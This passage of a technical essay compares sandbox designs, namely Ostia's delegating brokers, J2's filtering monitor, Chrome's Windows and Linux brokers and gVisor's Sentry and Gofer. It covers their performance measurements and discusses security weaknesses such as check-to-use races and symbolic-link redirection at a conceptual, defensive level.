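A broker can modify a program's request before carrying it out. If a program asks for `/etc/shadow`, the password file, the broker can open a version made for that program and return its descriptor, so the program keeps working without seeing the real passwords. Garfinkel preferred this kind of substitution to refusal whenever possible, because programs often react badly to errors their developers did not expect.

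Some filtering sandboxes can also change a call's arguments or return value, or run a single call with different privileges. Each of these features needs its own addition to the kernel, because the kernel carries out the call in the program's context. An Ostia broker's code sets which calls it makes, with which arguments and under which identity, so programmers can add these features to the broker without changing the kernel.

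The broker has the same freedom with network connections. When a program asks for a socket, the broker can return one that reaches the network through a firewall, using a relay protocol called SOCKS. It can also attach a *socket filter*, a Linux feature that restricts what may pass over a socket, before returning the socket. The filter limits later traffic, which the program sends and receives without asking the broker again. Removing the filter requires a call to `setsockopt`, which changes a socket's settings, and Ostia checks that call too. Ordinary files have no equivalent filter, so a broker that returns a file descriptor can choose the file and whether the program may read or write it, but can't restrict what the program writes.

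## What the comparison of Ostia and J2 measured

A broker does more work for each request than a monitor, because it keeps track of the program's state, looks up the file safely and then opens it. Garfinkel and colleagues measured the extra code and time this requires by comparing Ostia with J2, their earlier filtering sandbox. Both read the same policy format, which removes one source of difference. All the timings come from one laptop with a 1.8 GHz Pentium 4 and 1 GB of memory, running Linux 2.4.20. The researchers turned off system services and disabled the network interface, so the web server and its client exchanged data within the laptop.

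| Measurement | No sandbox | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of C in the kernel module | none | 1,400 | 200 |
| Lines of trusted code outside the kernel | none | 3,000 | 3,200 |
| One `geteuid` call (asks for the user's identity) | 1.00 µs | 9.70 µs | 12.42 µs |
| One `open` call | 3.92 µs | 20.42 µs | 31.16 µs |
| Serving 5,000 web pages | 10.85 s | 10.88 s | 10.90 s |
| Decompressing a 31 MB file | 3.13 s | 3.13 s | 3.13 s |
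| Encoding a 48 MB sound file | 14.91 s | 14.94 s | 14.92 s |
| Building a small program from source | 8.12 s | 8.78 s | 10.11 s |
| Opening and closing 1,000,000 files, 1 process | 3.90 s | 20.89 s | 31.07 s |
| The same work shared by 100 processes | 3.91 s | 375.96 s | 31.87 s |

### Code inside and outside the kernel

Ostia's kernel module is one seventh the size of J2's. It took a few days to write, compared with many weeks for J2's, which has to copy arguments and resolve file names.

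Outside the kernel, Ostia and J2 have nearly the same amount of trusted code, at 3,200 and 3,000 lines. Ostia's policy engine has 700 lines and J2's has 1,400, partly because Ostia's emulation library turns some calls into simpler ones before they reach the broker. The rest of Ostia's broker has 2,500 lines, compared with 1,600 for the rest of J2's monitor. The emulation library adds 1,000 lines of untrusted code to Ostia.

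Lines in the kernel matter more than lines outside it because a bug in the kernel module can expose the whole machine, while a bug in the monitor or broker generally makes the sandbox ineffective. Biggs, Lee and Heiser (2018) point out in *The Jury Is In* that any code running in the processor's privileged mode can bypass the system's security. They cite estimates of 0.5 to 6 faults per 1,000 lines of code. At those rates, J2's module would contain between one and eight faults, and Ostia's at most about one.

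A recent example is Copy Fail, a flaw in a single Linux kernel module that lets an ordinary user become root. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* (2026) lists it as actively exploited. Such flaws are also becoming easier to find. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* reports that the number of vulnerabilities discovered per kernel release has risen from about 500 to nearly 2,000 because AI is finding bugs that may have been there for years.

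Line counts are a crude measure of security, and Ostia's 200 lines could still contain a serious vulnerability. The original Janus had fewer than 3,000 lines but many security problems. `ptrace`, Linux's standard interface for tracing processes, had fewer than 300 lines and experienced maintainers, yet researchers found serious vulnerabilities in it in two successive kernel series.

Running Ostia as root further reduces its advantage, because its brokers then have administrator rights and an attacker who takes over one could do far more than escape the sandbox. The advantage also matters less because both modules are tiny compared with the kernel, which had about 26 million lines by 2018. A program confined by either sandbox still makes calls such as `read` directly, so a bug in the kernel code behind those calls threatens both equally.

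### The cost of one call

Ostia takes about half as long again as J2 to open a file. Garfinkel and colleagues broke the time down as follows:

| Part of an `open` call | J2 | Ostia |
|---|---|---|
| Opening the file | 3.92 µs | 3.92 µs |
| Intercepting the call and consulting the trusted process | 8.70 µs | 11.42 µs |
| Deciding whether the policy allows it | 3.27 µs | 9.26 µs |
| Other work in the kernel | 4.53 µs | 6.56 µs |
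| Total | 20.42 µs | 31.16 µs |

The Ostia paper measured each sandbox's total overhead directly and estimated its parts. It estimated the interception overhead as the time each sandbox added to `geteuid`, a call that does almost nothing itself. It estimated the time spent on the policy decision by repeating the test with the policy engine switched off and taking the difference. It attributed the remainder to kernel work such as copying file names and, in Ostia, passing the descriptor to the program.

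Ostia takes 10.74 microseconds longer than J2, and the policy decision accounts for 5.99 of them. J2's monitor mostly compares strings, because its kernel module has already resolved the name, while Ostia's broker often makes several system calls. Some of these calls probably perform the step-by-step lookup that protects the broker from symbolic links. If so, part of Ostia's extra time goes to a protection that J2 lacks, and the comparison overstates how much time delegation itself adds.

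Neither sandbox was heavily optimised, and other filtering sandboxes could be much slower. Provos (2003) measured one of them, Systrace, which Watson later attacked, in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*. On a 1.14 GHz Pentium III, an `open` call normally took 5.52 microseconds, but it took 139 when Systrace's separate checking process had to approve it. Each further directory in the path added about 30 microseconds.

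Consulting a separate process is still slow on newer hardware. *SysComb* (2026) compared ways of intercepting `getpid`, another trivial call, on a server running Linux 6.8. The call took 166 nanoseconds normally, 217 with a seccomp filter in the kernel and 5,167 when seccomp forwarded it to another process. Both a monitor and a broker add this kind of delay.

### Ordinary programs and a software build

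The time added to each call hardly affects most programs, because they make few calls that need checking. Serving web pages, decompressing a file and encoding sound all slowed by 0.5% or less under either sandbox. Results varied too much between runs for such small differences to show which sandbox is faster.

Garfinkel and colleagues chose the build as a worst case. It unpacks, configures and compiles gzip, a compression program with fewer than 10,000 lines of C, so it does little computation relative to its many restricted calls. J2 slowed the build by 8.1% and Ostia slowed it by 24.5%. Garfinkel and colleagues considered even Ostia's slowdown tolerable, since people rarely build untrusted software and can usually wait for it. That reasoning is weaker for AI agents that write software, because they may run builds and tests many times in one task.

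Filtering doesn't guarantee a faster build. Provos found that Systrace slowed a similar one by 31%, though on a different machine and operating system.

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) reports more recent figures for a sandbox designed for code run by AI agents. The kernel enforces the sandbox's fixed rules, and a supervising process performs some of the remaining calls itself, as a broker does. When the supervisor handled network messages, a short message and its reply took 55 microseconds instead of 20. The added time is negligible next to a request to a language model, which takes between a tenth of a second and ten seconds. Redis, a database server, ran at its normal speed, but that test shows little about how much delegating frequent calls slows a program, because it used the default fixed rules and very few calls went through the supervisor.

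### Do file opens explain the slower build?

The paper doesn't report how many files the build opened, but its timings allow a rough check. If opening files caused the whole slowdown, dividing the time added to the build by the time added to each `open` should give the number of opens:

```text
J2:     (8.78 − 8.12) s  ÷ (20.42 − 3.92) µs = 0.66 s ÷ 16.50 µs ≈ 40,000
Ostia: (10.11 − 8.12) s  ÷ (31.16 − 3.92) µs = 1.99 s ÷ 27.24 µs ≈ 73,000
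```

Both sandboxes ran the same build, so the two estimates of the number of opens should agree. If the build made 73,000 opens, J2 should have added about 1.2 seconds, nearly twice what it did add. If the build made 40,000, they would account for only about 1.1 of Ostia's 1.99 extra seconds.

A different mix of calls doesn't explain the mismatch. Ostia adds 1.3 times as much overhead as J2 to a `geteuid` call and 1.65 times as much to an `open`. If both sandboxes intercepted the same calls with these relative overheads, Ostia should have added at most about 1.65 times as much overhead to the build, but it added three times as much.

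Ostia probably has substantial overhead that the tests of single calls don't measure. The most likely source is starting programs, because each one needs a new broker and Ostia's own loader. The first call from each place in a program is also slower than later ones. These delays are a small part of a long-running program's total time, but they add up in a build, which starts many small programs that finish almost immediately.

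Some of the gap may still come from opening files. A compiler reads files several directories deep, and Ostia's lookup may take longer for these than for the file in the benchmark. Ostia may also send its broker some calls that J2 lets through unchecked. Garfinkel and colleagues did not measure any of these delays separately, so the calculation can't show how much each contributed.

Measurements of Systrace show such indirect overhead. Provos's build normally made about 137,000 system calls in total, but under Systrace it made about 726,000, because working out each file's full name required many more calls.

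### One shared monitor or many brokers

Each test opened and closed a million files in total, divided evenly among the processes. Ostia took between 31 and 33 seconds in every test. J2 was faster than Ostia with 1, 10 and 25 processes, but slower with 50, taking 55 seconds to Ostia's 33. The difference was largest with 100 processes, when J2 took 376 seconds and Ostia took 32.

Garfinkel and colleagues attribute J2's slowdown to its single monitor, whereas Ostia has a broker for each process. Whether processes share a monitor is a separate choice from whether to filter or delegate. The original Janus was a filtering sandbox with a monitor for each process, and J2's designers switched to a shared one because they expected it to reduce the load. Delegation does give designers a reason to use separate brokers, because a shared one could deadlock.

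A version of J2 with one monitor per process would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't test one. The closest substitute is the single-process test, where sharing a monitor makes no difference. J2 took about a third less time than Ostia in that test. The web server test didn't measure the effect of sharing either, because its client requested one page at a time. A busy server might have slowed down much more under J2.

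The paper attributes the bottleneck to a lack of parallelism, but this explanation is probably incomplete. The laptop's processor had only one core, so Ostia's brokers couldn't run at the same time either. Waiting in a queue would delay individual requests without making the total work take 18 times as long. Each request to J2 must also have taken longer to process as the number of processes grew, and the paper does not investigate why.

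### No test of actual attacks

Garfinkel and colleagues argue that Ostia is more secure than J2. They base this on Ostia's smaller kernel module and on an analysis of which races each design allows, and they did not measure how often attacks on either sandbox succeeded. The analysis is convincing for races on a call's arguments, but for races in the file system it depends on the broker's lookup code, and the paper reports no test of that code under attack.

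Watson's later attacks targeted neither J2 nor Ostia. A direct test would run the same program in each sandbox while a second process repeatedly replaced a permitted file with a link to a forbidden one, and would count how often the program obtained the forbidden file.

The performance results are also narrow, because they come from one pair of sandboxes on one machine, and the group that proposed delegation built and tested both sandboxes. The results show that a delegating sandbox could run ordinary programs at almost full speed with very little kernel code. They cannot establish how much slower delegation is than filtering in general, because J2 and Ostia also differ in how they check policies, start programs and handle many processes at once.

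## Brokers in Chrome and in Linux

Google's Chrome browser uses delegation. It is built from the open-source project Chromium and runs as several processes. A *renderer* process interprets web pages and runs their scripts. Like ghostscript, it is a large program that reads input from untrusted sources. A *browser process*, which has the user's ordinary rights, starts and controls the renderers. Chromium's design document *Sandbox* tells programmers to assume that a sandboxed process is running malicious code almost from the moment it starts.

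### What a Windows target can reach

On Windows, the browser process is the broker, and Chromium calls each confined process a *target*. Unlike Ostia and J2, Chrome's sandbox doesn't need a kernel module, and the user doesn't have to be an administrator. The sandbox relies on four features that Windows already has.

The most important is the *token*, a record of the user, groups and privileges that a process acts under. When a process tries to open a file or another protected object, Windows compares the token with the object's access list. A renderer's token has no privileges, and nearly all of its groups can be used only to deny access. According to Chromium's documentation, it is "near impossible" to find an existing resource that Windows will open for such a process.

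The other three features mostly cover what access lists miss. A *job object* stops the renderer from using the clipboard, changing display settings or starting other processes. Windows does not check messages between windows on the same desktop, so the renderer gets a separate, invisible *desktop* that keeps it away from the user's other windows. An *integrity level* ranks processes and objects, and renderers run at the lowest of five. Chromium's programmers consider this measure somewhat redundant but keep it as an additional defence.

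The browser process opens almost all the resources a renderer needs and gives it copies of their *handles*, the Windows counterpart of file descriptors.

Loading a program requires opening many files, which these restrictions would prevent. Chrome therefore gives a new target a second token, close to the user's normal one, which only its first thread can use. This way, the rules don't have to cover files needed only at startup. Once the target has loaded, it calls `LowerToken()` to discard this token permanently. Before that call, the target must not process hostile input, and it must close any sensitive handles it has opened, since a handle keeps working after the token is gone.

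### One file rule, step by step

Some code inside a target expects to open files itself, and programmers can't always change it. For such code the broker can define exceptions, called rules, before it starts the target. Chromium's document gives this example:

```cpp
AddRule(SUBSYS_FILES, FILES_ALLOW_READONLY, L"c:\\temp\\app_log\\d*.dmp")
```

The doubled backslashes are how C++ writes single ones, and the star stands for any run of characters. The rule lets the target read files in `c:\temp\app_log` whose names begin with "d" and end in ".dmp". A request for `domino.dmp` goes as follows:

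1. Code in the target calls the Windows function that opens files. Chrome has patched this function, so the call goes to Chrome's own code.
2. That code compares the request with a copy of the policy inside the target. The name matches, so it sends the request to the broker.
3. The broker compares the request with the policy again.
4. The broker opens the file for reading and returns the result to the target.

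The rule allows only reading, so a request to write to `domino.dmp` fails, and a request to read `report.dmp` also fails because the name begins with the wrong letter.

The broker can repeat a call exactly, issue it with different parameters, or refuse it, as an Ostia broker can. Similar rules can cover named pipes (channels between processes), the registry (the Windows settings database), process creation, and objects that processes use to coordinate. Each target can have its own rules, which stay fixed while it runs.

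### Why interception adds no security

Chromium's document says that the interception and messaging mechanism "does not provide security" and exists for compatibility. An attacker who controls the target can remove the patches and call Windows directly, but Windows then checks the target's token and refuses access. The attacker can also skip the policy check at step 2 and send the broker any message, but the broker does its own check at step 3. The check inside the target only saves time by stopping requests that the broker would refuse anyway.

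For the same reason, Ostia's emulation library did not need to be trusted. Ostia's module relies on a list of blocked calls, but Windows checks access to the object itself, whichever call the target uses to reach it. This check does not protect objects that have no access list. For example, malware in a target can read and write any file on a disk formatted with the old FAT file system if it can guess the file's path.

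Chromium's statement does not cover the broker's own decisions. A target with no rules has only the handles the browser process gives it, and each rule adds access. An overly broad rule, or a broker that misapplies a rule, weakens the confinement that Windows provides.

### Chrome's Linux file broker

Chromium's *Linux Sandboxing* describes two layers of protection. The first cuts a process off from most resources, and the second limits which parts of the kernel it can reach. According to Chromium's *The Linux Sandbox*, the first layer gives a renderer an empty, read-only root directory and no direct access to the network or other processes. The second layer is a seccomp filter that runs on every system call. Chromium's programmers would like to use Landlock too, but have not adopted it.

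A seccomp filter cannot distinguish one file from another, so Chrome uses it to block sandboxed processes from opening any file directly. A broker process decides which paths to allow and opens those files for them.

This file broker serves *utility processes*, not renderers. In Jiang's *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?* (2023), a thread on Chromium's security mailing list, the Google engineer Matt Denton explained that renderer code must explicitly ask the browser process for a file. It does so through Mojo, Chrome's system for messages between processes. Utility processes often contain code from outside the project, such as audio and graphics libraries. Some of these libraries come already compiled, so Chrome's programmers cannot change them to use Mojo.

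Each of these utility processes has its own broker. While the process still has a single thread and has not yet entered the sandbox, it forks, as Chromium's *broker_process.cc* (2012) shows. The child becomes the broker and the parent becomes the confined process. An attempt to open a file then works like this:

1. A library calls `open`. The filter makes the kernel send the process a signal, `SIGSYS`, instead of carrying out the call.
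2. The signal runs a handler inside the process, which sends the file's name and the requested kind of access to the broker over a Unix domain socket.
3. The broker compares the name with its list of permitted paths. If it finds a match, it opens the file.
4. The broker sends back the descriptor, and the handler returns it to the library as the result of `open`.

The handler usually checks its own copy of the policy before step 2. Chromium's *broker_client.h* (2014) gives the same reason as on Windows, which is that the handler avoids sending the broker a message when it can predict a refusal. This matters because the broker has only one thread. According to a comment in Chromium's *broker_process.h* (2012), outside libraries try to open many files they don't need, and every request has to pass through the same channel. Ostia gave each thread its own broker, so requests from different threads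 didn't have to queue for a single one.

Chrome's broker also offers much less than Ostia's. It can open, rename, delete and inspect files, create and remove directories, read the target of a symbolic link, check access permissions and watch a file for changes. It has no command for receiving data from a socket, the operation that could deadlock a shared broker in Ostia. The request loop and the code for these operations take up 545 lines in Chromium's *broker_host.cc*, not counting the policy checks and message handling, which are in other files.

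Chrome's filter is also less likely than Ostia's module to go out of date. Programmers must list every system call that the confined code may need. If they overlook one, a library may stop working, but it does not gain access.

### What the Linux broker has to get right

Even this small broker has to reproduce some of the kernel's behaviour. On Linux, `/proc/self/` is a directory of information about whichever process looks it up. If the broker opened a path there unchanged, it would get information about itself. Chromium's code therefore replaces `self` with the confined process's ID after checking the policy and before opening the file.

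The broker changes other requests too. When it creates a file, it ignores the permissions the program asked for and makes the file accessible only to its owner. For some files, the policy requires the broker to delete that name immediately after opening the file, which leaves the program with a usable descriptor.

Chrome's broker passes the whole path to `openat` in a single call, rather than opening it one part at a time as Garfinkel advises. The call does not make the kernel refuse symbolic links, so a link put in place after the check could redirect it. The program cannot alter the text of the path. When a rule names one exact file, the broker uses the path from its own list instead of the program's text, according to a comment in Chromium's permission code.

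The remaining risk depends on who can change the directories along the path. The confined program has no command for creating links, but another program may be able to, and a policy that permits renaming could let the confined program move an existing link into place. A single `openat` is reasonable for system directories that only an administrator can change, but would be a poor choice for an AI agent's working directory, where untrusted code can create links.

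A broker can also return a descriptor that gives a confined process too much access. The code for another of Chromium's Linux message channels stops with a fatal error if asked to send such a process a directory descriptor. With a directory descriptor, the process could call `openat` on a path containing `..` and reach the real file system.

### Seccomp notifications offer both designs

Chrome's Linux broker needs a signal handler inside the confined process to forward each call. Since version 5.0, Linux can notify an outside process of a call directly. The Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)* calls the confined program the *target* and the outside process the *supervisor*.

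The target's seccomp filter selects which system calls to refer to the supervisor. When the target makes one of these calls, the kernel suspends the target and gives the supervisor the call's number, its arguments and an identifier for the notification. For `open("report.txt")`, the argument is only the address of the name, so the supervisor reads the name from the target's memory. It can then tell the kernel to continue the call, or handle the request itself and choose the result the target receives.

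The manual's example program does both with `mkdir`, the call that creates a directory:

| Directory requested | What the supervisor does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| `/tmp/x` | Creates the directory and supplies the result | Delegating |
| `./sub` | Tells the kernel to run the target's own call | Filtering |
| `/xxx` | Supplies an error code | Refused, as either design could do |

For `/tmp/x`, the target's `mkdir` returns 6, the length of the path, whereas a real `mkdir` returns 0 on success. The supervisor can report any result, regardless of what it did.

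Continuing a call brings back the check-to-use race, because another thread in the target can overwrite the name after the supervisor has approved it. J2 was safer against this race because it kept a copy of the name in the kernel.

*seccomp_unotify.2* warns that the mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added the warning after Jann Horn of Google reported the need for it. Letting a call continue is safe only if something else will stop it when its arguments become harmful. The manual's example is a manager for *containers*, groups of processes with their own restricted view of the system. Processes in a container may attach a temporary file system held in memory, but not a disk. The manager can attach an approved disk for them, and it can let a request for a temporary file system continue. If a process then changes that request to name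 a disk, the kernel's ordinary permission check refuses it.

The warning covers the whole mechanism, but the race it describes arises only when the supervisor lets a call continue. The supervisor can instead copy the name, check the copy and open the file from that copy, as a broker would. Since Linux 5.9 it can also install the descriptor in the target's table and have the suspended `open` return it, which allows delegation without an emulation library. The target must not be able to install a second filter, because some filter results take precedence over a notification and would bypass the supervisor.

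A signal can interrupt the target while the supervisor is performing the call, and the target may then reuse the memory that held the name. The supervisor would read arbitrary bytes and act on them. To prevent this, it must confirm that the notification is still valid after each read and before using the data. Ostia's broker doesn't have this problem, because the library sends it the name in a message.

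The kernel may also restart a call after a signal interrupts it, and the supervisor then receives a second notification. A supervisor that has already acted on the first could rename a file or send a message twice. If the call is one that waits, such as accepting a network connection, the supervisor receives no notice of the interruption and may keep waiting after the target's call has ended.

A supervisor also has to interpret names and numbers as the target would. In the Linux man-pages' sample code for opening a file, the supervisor reuses the directory descriptor number from the target's request in its own call. In the supervisor's descriptor table, that number may refer to a different directory or to nothing. The sample is simplified, but a real broker that copied it could check one file and open another. Ostia's record of each program's working directory addresses a similar problem.

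### Broker bugs become sandbox escapes

A hijacked process can send its broker any message, at any time and in any order. Every service the broker offers is therefore open to attack, including the code that only unpacks messages. A mistake in that code can let the attacker out of the sandbox even if the operating system's restrictions work perfectly. MITRE's *CVE-2025-2783* (2025) records a flaw in Mojo on Windows as a sandbox escape. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chrome Zero-Day Actively Exploited in Attacks by Mem3nt0 mori* reports that attackers used the flaw in 2025 to run code in Chrome's browser process, in attacks mainly on organisations in Russia and Belarus.

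A hostile renderer can send requests to the services that the browser process offers it through Mojo, which is separate from the simple channel that forwards Windows calls under rules like the one for `d*.dmp`. Counting the file rules therefore greatly understates what the renderer can attack.

The damage an attacker can do by taking over a broker depends on what the broker is allowed to do. On Windows the broker is the browser process, which runs at the same integrity level as most desktop programs, so an attacker who takes it over gains much of the user's access. The Linux file broker is a separate process that only handles file access. According to a comment in Chromium's code, its programmers control which system calls the broker makes so that they can "loosely sandbox it" too. An attacker who takes over that broker may still face a second set of restrictions.

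As with Ostia, a confined process can still exploit bugs in the kernel code it calls directly. According to Chromium's document, Windows offers no practical way to stop sandboxed code from calling system services. Chrome reduces the exposure by blocking renderers from one large component, `win32k.sys`, and on Linux the seccomp filter rejects unneeded calls early. The remaining calls still run in the host's kernel, whereas gVisor handles a program's system calls in its own code.

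## How gVisor answers system calls itself

gVisor puts a second implementation of Linux between the program and the host's kernel. The program therefore makes no direct calls to the host's kernel, not even the ones, such as `read`, that Ostia and Chrome let through.

gVisor's *Security Model* uses Dirty Cow, a Linux bug, to show why this matters. An attacker could open a particular file in `/proc`, use several threads to trigger a race inside the kernel, and gain control of a page of the system's memory. Each call in such an attack can look ordinary, so a sandbox that checks calls one at a time may allow them all.

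### The Sentry, the Gofer and the platform

The *Sentry* acts as a kernel for the confined program but runs as an ordinary process on the host. It has its own process table, memory management, file systems and network code. It is written in Go, which prevents many of the memory errors common in C. The *platform* catches the program's system calls and hands them to the Sentry. The *Gofer* is a separate process outside the sandbox that gives the Sentry access to files.

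The Sentry can handle some calls without the host. When a program calls `getpid` to ask for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table. But if a program reads from a pipe that another program in the sandbox hasn't written to yet, the Sentry may use the host's `futex` call to wait. The Sentry's host calls therefore don't correspond one to one with the program's calls, as gVisor's introduction for security researchers explains.

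gVisor's *Platform Guide* describes two platforms that the project still supports. KVM uses the processor's virtualisation features and is generally the fastest choice on a physical machine. Systrap, the default since mid-2023, doesn't need those features and usually works better inside a virtual machine.

*Releasing Systrap* (Bogomolov, 2023) explains how the Systrap platform catches a system call. A seccomp filter makes the kernel send the program a `SIGSYS` signal, which Chrome's Linux file broker also relies on. A handler inside the program then writes the request into memory it shares with the Sentry. Because signals are slow, Systrap then replaces the instructions that made the call with a jump to code that does the handler's job, much as Ostia's library does. An attacker gains nothing by removing the handler, as with Ostia's library.

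### Opening and reading report.txt

Suppose Ana's document viewer runs in gVisor, with the directory that holds report.txt available inside the sandbox. In gVisor's stricter configuration, opening and reading the file works like this:

1. The viewer calls `open("report.txt")`. The platform catches the call and passes it to the Sentry.
2. The Sentry works out which file the name refers to, using its own record of the viewer's working directory and of the file system.
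3. The Sentry asks the Gofer for the file. The Gofer opens it on the host and passes a descriptor to the Sentry.
4. The Sentry keeps that descriptor. It adds an entry to the table it maintains for the viewer and returns the entry's number, 3.
5. The viewer calls `read` on number 3, and the platform catches this call as well.
6. The Sentry finds the host descriptor behind number 3, makes its own `read` call to the host and gives the viewer the data.

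Number 3 means nothing to the host's kernel, because it exists only in the Sentry's table.

| | J2 | Ostia | gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the file on the host | The viewer, once the monitor allows it | The broker | The Gofer, or the Sentry in the default configuration |
| Reads the file from the host | The viewer | The viewer | The Sentry |
| What the viewer holds | A host descriptor | A host descriptor | A number in the Sentry's table |
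| Calls the host's kernel runs for the viewer | All allowed calls | Calls that use a descriptor or harmless process state | None |

The Sentry has to track everything a kernel would, not just the few facts that Ostia's broker records, because no other kernel tracks it for the program.

Steps 3 and 4 repeat Ostia's design, with the Sentry as the confined program and the Gofer as its broker. According to gVisor (2019), the Sentry "can't even open a file!"

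### "Is this just a ptrace sandbox?"

gVisor's security documentation answers this question, and the answer is no. A ptrace sandbox is a filtering sandbox that inspects and approves a program's calls through `ptrace`. gVisor's document lists two weaknesses of this design. The sandbox may approve a call that triggers a kernel bug, because the program still has direct access to part of the kernel. It also can't avoid check-to-use races without disabling threads. The point about races applies to monitors such as J2's, though not to every filter.

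gVisor once caught system calls with a mode of `ptrace` in which the kernel never carries out the call, whereas a filtering sandbox lets an approved call continue into the kernel. The Sentry works out the result and writes it into the program's registers, and the program continues as if the kernel had handled the call.

Because the Sentry answers system calls itself instead of approving them for the host kernel to run, the program can't change an argument between a monitor's check and the host kernel's use of it. The Sentry can still have races of its own, for example if it reads a file name from the program's memory twice. gVisor's developers continuously test the Sentry with generated inputs, partly to find such races.

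### Why the Sentry runs under a filter

Reimplementing Linux creates many opportunities for mistakes, and the Sentry handles hostile input directly. According to *Containing a Real Vulnerability* (Voznika, 2020), gVisor's developers assume that an attacker will take over the Sentry, so they confine it.

The Sentry runs as a user with almost no rights, and when Voznika wrote, its root directory contained only `/proc`. A seccomp filter limited which host calls the Sentry could make and with which arguments. The filter forbade `open`, `execve` and `socket`, so an attacker in control of the Sentry couldn't open files, run programs or create network connections on the host. The confined program could still use all three calls because the Sentry implemented them.

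Voznika illustrates both layers with CVE-2020-14386, a Linux bug in a fast method of receiving network packets. A program could ask to reserve so much space before each packet that the kernel miscalculated where to put the data and wrote up to 10 bytes outside the intended memory. By default, Docker gave its containers the right needed for this attack. The attack didn't work in gVisor because the Sentry doesn't implement that method. Even if the Sentry had contained the same bug, exploiting it would have given the attacker control of the Sentry, not the host.

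The attacker would still have the descriptors the Sentry already held. In 2020 these included log files and a socket that could send any packet to the network. The Sentry normally writes the packet headers, so the program controls only the contents, but an attacker who has taken over the Sentry can forge the headers too. Voznika acknowledged that this exposed more of the host than the developers wanted.

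Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, measured the exposure of five products in their default configurations. gVisor's filter allowed 84 host calls and covered all 30 of the Sentry's threads. They also tested which of 14 kernel features associated with past exploits a confined program could reach. It could reach 5 in gVisor, the fewest of the five, compared with 7 in a product based on Firecracker, a small virtual machine, and 11 in an ordinary container. A reachable feature is not necessarily exploitable, and in gVisor the code that responds may belong to the Sentry.

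The second layer also slows gVisor down, because the host checks each of the Sentry's calls against the filter. Perot (2024), in *Optimizing seccomp usage in gVisor*, timed builds of Abseil, a C++ library, with the real filter and with one that allowed everything. The build finished up to 3.4 seconds (about 3.6%) sooner with the filter that allowed everything. The real filter accounted for up to about 15% of gVisor's total overhead. These figures imply that gVisor added roughly 23 seconds, or around 30%, to a build that took about 72 seconds without it.

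Published vulnerability counts are a poor guide to how often the Sentry, the first layer, fails. According to gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting*, a Sentry exploit alone can't escape to the host, and the project doesn't normally assign a CVE number to a flaw whose effects stay inside one sandbox.

### Why every file operation went through the Gofer

The Gofer dates from gVisor's use inside Google, before the company released the code in 2018. Programs there needed files from remote storage systems that required keys. The developers couldn't give the keys to a sandbox that an attacker might take over, so they created the Gofer, a trusted process outside the sandbox, to hold them. For simplicity, it also served local files.

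The public version of gVisor, called `runsc`, kept this arrangement even though its files were normally on the same machine. The Gofer no longer had a remote key to protect, but the Sentry still relied on it for file operations. Ranjan (2023), in *Rootfs Overlay*, divides the overhead into exchanging messages with the Gofer and making the host call that performs the operation. The Sentry could answer some requests from a copy of the file tree in memory, but creating a directory or renaming a file still required both steps.

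gVisor's developers reduced this cost in two ways in 2023. One change concerned the container's *root file system*, the files that come with its software. The container discards its changes to these files when it ends, so the host doesn't need to see them as they happen. The Sentry now keeps the changes in a layer of its own, with the data in its memory or in a single host file. Ranjan tested this with `fsstress`, a program that rapidly creates and modifies many files, and its running time fell from 262.79 seconds to 3.18. That is an extreme case, but the change also halved gVisor's overhead in a build of Abseil.

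By default, this layer doesn't help with directories that the container shares with the host, such as a source code folder, because changes there have to reach the host. The other change, *directfs*, lets the Sentry operate on files without calling the Gofer each time. Ranjan (2023), in *Goferless Filesystem Available*, announced it as an option in March and as the default in May.

### What directfs lets the Sentry do

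With directfs, the Gofer assembles the container's files in a separate *mount namespace*, a private view of the file system that contains nothing else from the host. The Sentry runs in its own mount namespace, which is empty. When the sandbox starts, the Gofer passes the Sentry a descriptor for the top directory of each file tree the container may use. To open report.txt, the Sentry calls `openat` with one of these descriptors and a path below it. It can create directories and inspect files in the same way.

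This required several new permissions. The Sentry's filter had to allow `openat` and similar calls, which it had previously blocked. The Sentry also received `CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE` and `CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH`, which let a process bypass ordinary permission checks on files. Linux calls these rights capabilities, but they each grant part of the administrator's power and have little to do with Hardy's capabilities.

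The developers also added restrictions. The filter allows `openat` only with `O_NOFOLLOW`, which it can check reliably because the flag is part of a numeric argument. The Sentry has no access to the host's `/proc`, and gVisor makes sure the Sentry starts with no other host directory open.

`O_NOFOLLOW` applies only to the last part of a path, so the filter alone doesn't prevent an earlier part from being a link. The separate file trees limit what such a path can reach. A link to an absolute path leads to the Sentry's own root directory, which is empty, and `..` cannot go above the top of the container's files. gVisor can therefore safely pass directory descriptors to a confined process, a practice Chrome's programmers forbid on one of their channels.

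gVisor's announcement of directfs reports that `stat`, the call that inspects a file, became more than twice as fast. Real workloads took 12% less time, and loading Ruby, a programming language, took 17% less. The tests used directories shared with the host, where the other 2023 change has no effect.

### A directory in place of a broker call

Directfs lets the Sentry open files without requesting each one from the Gofer. Instead, the Gofer gives the Sentry access to whole directories at the start, and the host's kernel then prevents the Sentry from reaching files outside them.

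Directfs hardly changes which files an attacker in control of the Sentry could reach, because the Gofer already served all of the container's files. But it lets the attacker directly call much more of the host kernel's file-system code, which previously had to be reached through the Gofer. Because file operations no longer each pass through the Gofer, it also can't refuse or record individual ones. Ostia's policy could allow access to report.txt and forbid access to the file next to it, but a directory descriptor gives access to both.

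gVisor's *Filesystem* says that turning directfs off makes gVisor more secure but slower. This is more accurate than the announcement's claim that the developers bypassed the Gofer "without compromising security", because directfs removes a barrier even if the remaining ones hold. The announcement acknowledges that gVisor now depends less on its system call filter and more on Linux's isolation of file systems.

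Directfs is still on by default in 2026. Administrators can turn it off with `--directfs=false`, which restores the stricter filter and removes the extra rights. The Sentry can't open a file in that configuration, but it can by default.

Dangerzone, an application that converts suspicious documents into safe PDFs for journalists, uses the stricter setting. According to its development history (Métaireau, Pyrgiotis and Perot, 2024), Perot turned directfs off in September 2024 because document conversion doesn't need to be fast and he wanted to guarantee that the process opened no files. Pyrgiotis reversed the change in October because it caused a problem on Tails, a privacy-focused version of Linux, and Métaireau turned directfs off again in November. Dangerzone does much the same job as the document viewers that Janus confined, and the lost speed matters little when converting one document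 at a time.

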